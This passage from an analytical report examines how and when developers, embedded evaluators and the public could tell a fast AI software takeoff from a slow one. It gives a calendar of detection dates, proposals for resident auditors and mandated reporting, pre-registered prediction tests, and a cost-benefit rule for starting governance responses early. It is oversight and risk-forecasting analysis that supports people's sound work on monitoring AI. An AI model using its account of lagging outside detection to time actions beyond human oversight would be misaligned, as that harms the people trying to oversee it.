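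Observers also have evidence from outside the model, such as interviews, the share of research that is automated, or the compute that companies use for their agents. This evidence could let them decide sooner, and the detection law doesn't limit how much it can help. The law does apply to any summary of the same record. An observer who sees only quarterly totals can't do better than one who sees every improvement.

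Even in a complete record, whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale of measurement. In Ord's example, the best chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. If an observer treats equal gains in points as equal improvements, but equal improvements in the model are equal percentage gains in software quality, the record could show acceleration where the model has steady growth, or the reverse.

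The model also keeps r constant, leaves out shortages of compute and data, and gives the observer only two hypotheses. A verdict of "accelerating" is therefore weaker evidence of a coming explosion than the table suggests. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fit the past well, but population growth later slowed. Ord thinks AI progress may well accelerate while automation shortens the feedback loop, settle into a faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. An observer who applied the test correctly in the first phase would conclude that progress was accelerating, although no blow-up would follow.

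## When decisive evidence can arrive, and how to prepare for it

The tests for acceleration measure time from when AI takes over the research, so a calendar of the evidence must begin with a guess at that date. The nearest milestone with published forecasts is the Automated Coder, which replaces a leading company's coding staff but not its researchers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The calendar below uses these three dates as its early, middle and late cases.

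### A calendar of evidence

The calendar is based on a guess that AI will take six months to go from doing all the coding to doing all the research. The actual time depends on how fast research taste improves, and each extra month would delay every later date by a month. Once AI does all the research, the slow and fast runs follow the simplest feedback model. A developer that tracks its own software progress with an error of half a doubling would need about ten months to tell the two runs apart.

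Outsiders have to wait longer. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. The table assumes that an embedded evaluator also takes 11 weeks, and that other outsiders can start only when the company releases the model.

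| Event | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder arrives | July 2027 | January 2030 | January 2035 |
| AI does all the AI research | January 2028 | July 2030 | July 2035 |
| Developer can tell a fast run from a slow one | November 2028 | May 2031 | May 2036 |
| Embedded evaluator can tell | January 2029 | July 2031 | July 2036 |
| Public can tell, if the company releases the model after six weeks | March 2029 | September 2031 | September 2036 |
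| Software quality becomes infinite in the fast run | May 2029 | November 2031 | November 2036 |
| Public can tell, if the company holds the model back for six months | July 2029 | January 2032 | January 2037 |

In the fast run, software improves a lot during the waits, even though they are short compared with the seven and a half years between the early and late dates. Software is improving about 2.5 times as fast as at the start when the developer can first tell, four times as fast when the evaluator finishes, and about six times as fast when the public finds out in the six-week case. Between the developer's date and that public date, software gets about ten times better.

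With a six-month hold, the public would see the evidence two months after the date when the model reaches infinite progress. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but people outside the company would still learn about the takeoff only when most of it was over. With a deployment delay, the model would not reach infinity, and detection would come later.

### Who can know first

AI companies use new systems internally first, so a developer could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is patchy.

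They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports and placing independent auditors inside some AI companies. They compare the auditors to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at nuclear plants. For judging takeoff speed, the most useful item on their list may be how a company divides its research budget among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Outsiders can't estimate the returns to research well without knowing that split, and not having it weakened Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

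In the calendar, an embedded evaluator would see the evidence about six weeks before the public if the company releases its model quickly, and six months before if it doesn't. An evaluator with continuous access could probably take less time than the 11 weeks METR took. But access doesn't guarantee publication, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment showed. A government that wants early warning therefore needs a right to see the evaluator's findings, even if the public sees them later.

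AI researchers disagree about how long companies will hold models back. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons for keeping them internal were that a release helps competitors and that serving customers uses scarce compute. The main reason for releasing them was that companies need to raise billions every year, so they have to show investors growing revenue.

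Some interviewees expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the strongest model for themselves. Public benchmark scores would then keep rising, but they wouldn't measure the strongest model. One forecasting researcher said that a lot of internal-only use of very advanced systems would itself point to a fast takeoff. Such use is weak evidence, though, because a company could also hold a model back in a slow takeoff, for safety or because it lacks the compute to serve it.

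### Why slow takeoffs are harder to confirm

In a fast takeoff, decisive evidence arrives late but accumulates quickly. Until AI does most of the research, progress can speed up in both slow and fast takeoffs, so acceleration alone doesn't distinguish them. People with access to the data could go from knowing very little to near certainty between the sixth and twelfth months after full automation.

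A slow takeoff has no single decisive moment, because each month without an explosion is also compatible with an explosion that takes longer to build. Li and colleagues' illustrative distribution gives a 74% chance that r is above 1, in which case progress would eventually explode under full automation. If AI takes over all the research and no explosion follows, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 59% after 17 months, 30% after five years and 18% after ten. The remaining probability of an explosion is mostly on values of r just above 1. Measuring the pace of progress would lower the probability faster, but it couldn't rule out a very weak acceleration either.

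Someone who expects a fast takeoff would have to decide what lack of acceleration would change their mind. A reasonable standard is a year in which AI does nearly all of a company's research, compute and staff stay roughly constant, and software progress doesn't speed up. They could still argue that some last bottleneck remains and that progress will accelerate once AI removes it. That could be true, but if they can always make this argument, no evidence can count against a fast takeoff.

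Progress that keeps speeding up after AI does about three quarters of the research would be evidence against a slow takeoff, because the slow run in Tadepalli's model has begun to decelerate by then. The evidence would count only if neither extra compute nor a company catching up with its rivals explained the speedup. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could then defend that view only by arguing that the speedup will soon end.

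The time between successive rounds of improvement could help distinguish a spurt from something longer. Ord wants researchers to measure this generation time carefully. If the interval between a company's internal models fell from six months to one month and was still shrinking, a slow setting would be hard to defend. Ord doubts that METR's time horizon is the right measure here, because a horizon can become infinite while other measures of intelligence stay finite.

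### Stated expectations and bets

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote for the AI Futures Project that he didn't expect much evidence on takeoff speed in the following year, and that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more. He was mostly right about the next eight months, since the project's August update made only modest changes to its takeoff estimates.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic is more substantial, but it is mainly evidence about the period before full automation. The AI Futures Project had not published another timelines update by late November, so its forecasts don't yet reflect the assessment.

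Field and colleagues asked their interviewees which milestones or evidence would change their minds, and 22 of the 25 discussed this. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. One researcher at a leading AI company proposed watching for a 40-hour time horizon, which he thought was perhaps five doublings away. Others suggested watching for a model that writes 10,000 correct lines of code, or one that trains a small language model with very little human help.

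Most of these milestones would show that automated research is close, but AI would pass them in either a slow or a fast takeoff. A researcher at a large technology company suggested a more useful sign, saying they would take an explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. This skill is close to research taste. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste. However, the tasks had verifiable answers, and it isn't clear how well they represent choosing a research direction.

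The interviews took place before most of 2026's progress, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, but the split among them is still informative. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. The two groups could see the same benchmark rise and draw different conclusions, because they disagree about what automating AI research still requires.

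*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's effects will take decades to unfold because businesses and institutions adapt slowly, even when the technology improves quickly. A software explosion at one AI company wouldn't by itself refute this. The argument would be seriously weakened if ordinary firms handed whole jobs to AI within a year or two of AI being able to do them, or if AI had large effects that don't require firms to adopt it, such as cyberattacks that spread faster than defenders could respond.

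Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to settle part of the takeoff dispute with a bet. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, expected a much more abrupt takeoff than Christiano did. In 2021 they held long written discussions to find a near-term prediction they disagreed on, which was difficult because much of what each expected before takeoff was compatible with the other's view.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that they disagreed about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast did better.

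The result is only weak evidence about takeoff. With probabilities of 8% and 16%, the likelihood ratio is 2, which moves someone evenly split between the two forecasters to 67% for Yudkowsky. Even that update is about who better forecast AI's mathematical ability, which could improve surprisingly fast even if AI research accelerates only gradually. A bet bears directly on takeoff speed only if the slow and fast models imply different odds for it, and few near-term events meet that condition.

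### Writing the test down in advance

A useful prediction includes an indicator, a threshold, a date and the automated share, all set before the data arrive. The next table gives such predictions for the simplest feedback model, using the same slow and fast runs as the calendar.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Number of times a company's software quality has doubled |
| Automated share | The count starts when AI does every task on a fixed list of AI research tasks |
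| Date | Ten months after the count starts |
| Threshold | 2.6 doublings, halfway between the slow run's 1.9 and the fast run's 3.4 |

If the measurement has an error of half a doubling, it falls on the wrong side of the threshold about 6% of the time. Steady exponential progress would give 2.2 doublings, also below the threshold, so a low result would count against the fast run without showing that progress was slowing down.

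In the same record, forecasters should state who makes the measurement, which earlier period is the baseline, and what to conclude if AI hasn't reached the required share by a certain year. These details matter because forecasters are tempted to adjust them later. The AI Futures Project ran into this when it graded *AI 2027*. One prediction used a survey to track public attention to AI, and the survey showed no progress. The project thought attention had clearly grown, and wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. It had also lowered its estimate of research uplift at the start of the scenario, which partly explains why uplift seemed further behind schedule than the other measures. Both revisions may be correct. But if forecasters can change the measure or the baseline after seeing the result, we can't tell whether a prediction failed or was badly worded.

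Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed worried about fixed thresholds. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the risk it stands for. Another warned that a line set too early could hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless. A third thought that AI might cross any threshold chosen now without much happening, and that people would later find the choice "pretty silly".

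These objections are strongest against thresholds that trigger a ban. A threshold that triggers an outside review does less harm if it is wrong, and the reviewers can replace it with a better one. Many of the interviewees who doubted red lines preferred requirements to report on research automation, which would also provide data for choosing better thresholds.

Efficiency progress is a natural indicator to track because it is the largest source of uncertainty in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A test that starts only at full automation comes too late for some purposes, so it makes sense to add an earlier one, such as checking whether progress is still speeding up when AI does 80% of the research.

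### Starting before the evidence is decisive

Whether to wait for the test depends on how long a response takes. Li and colleagues derive a rule for how late a response can start, assuming that the fast run is real and that each improvement doubles software quality. To have a 95% chance of being ready before the blow-up, a response must start while the expected doubling time is at least the response's length divided by 2.148. In their example, a twelve-month response must start while software still takes at least 5.59 months to double. The table applies the rule to shorter responses as well, for a run that starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

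| Time the response takes | Shortest doubling time at which it can start | Latest start in the fast run |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.6 months | Before AI takes over the research |
| 6 months | 2.8 months | Before the second doubling |
| 3 months | 1.4 months | Before the fifth doubling |
| 1 month | 0.5 months | Before the ninth doubling |

The test for acceleration needs nine doublings in this case, so even a one-month response would have to start before the result was known. If progress comes in 1% steps, the test finishes much sooner, with at least nine months left in most runs, so shorter responses could start after it, but a twelve-month response could not. Nobody knows in advance how lumpy progress will be, and these figures assume observers know the model and its parameters.

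Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and conclude that governments should prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland argued for concentrating on fast takeoffs because people could deal with slow ones later. His median estimate for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was about two years, with a 20% chance of more than about ten.

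The objection is that this justifies acting on weak evidence. If a response has to start before anyone can tell a fast takeoff from a slow one, it will start in many cases where the takeoff turns out to be slow. Someone who considers a catastrophe bad enough could use even a small probability of it to justify almost any measure. Holding back AI development would also delay medical and scientific benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. False alarms would also make people less willing to respond to the next warning.

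But waiting has a downside too, because a government that waited three months after full automation would lose that time and learn almost nothing.

One way to weigh the two is to compare the cost of a response with the loss it would prevent in a fast takeoff. If a response costs a tenth as much as that loss and is useless in a slow takeoff, it is worth starting when the chance of a fast takeoff is above 10%. If it costs half as much, the chance has to be above 50%. Cheap measures, such as emergency plans, war games and better measurement, can therefore start on weak evidence, while a broad halt to AI research needs much stronger evidence. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the probabilities and losses are still guesses, but people have to state their guesses to make the comparison, so others can dispute them.

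Measurement deserves priority among the cheap preparations because it also improves later decisions. An embedded evaluator who starts before full automation can record the baseline that the acceleration test needs, which can't be collected afterwards.

The hardest cases are responses that take a long time to arrange and have major downsides, such as an international agreement to limit the pace of AI development. Decisive evidence would probably come too late to start negotiating one, but imposing limits without it could delay useful technology unnecessarily. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing the tools for verifying such an agreement before one exists. That would get some of the slow work done early and leave the decision about whether to limit development until there was more evidence.
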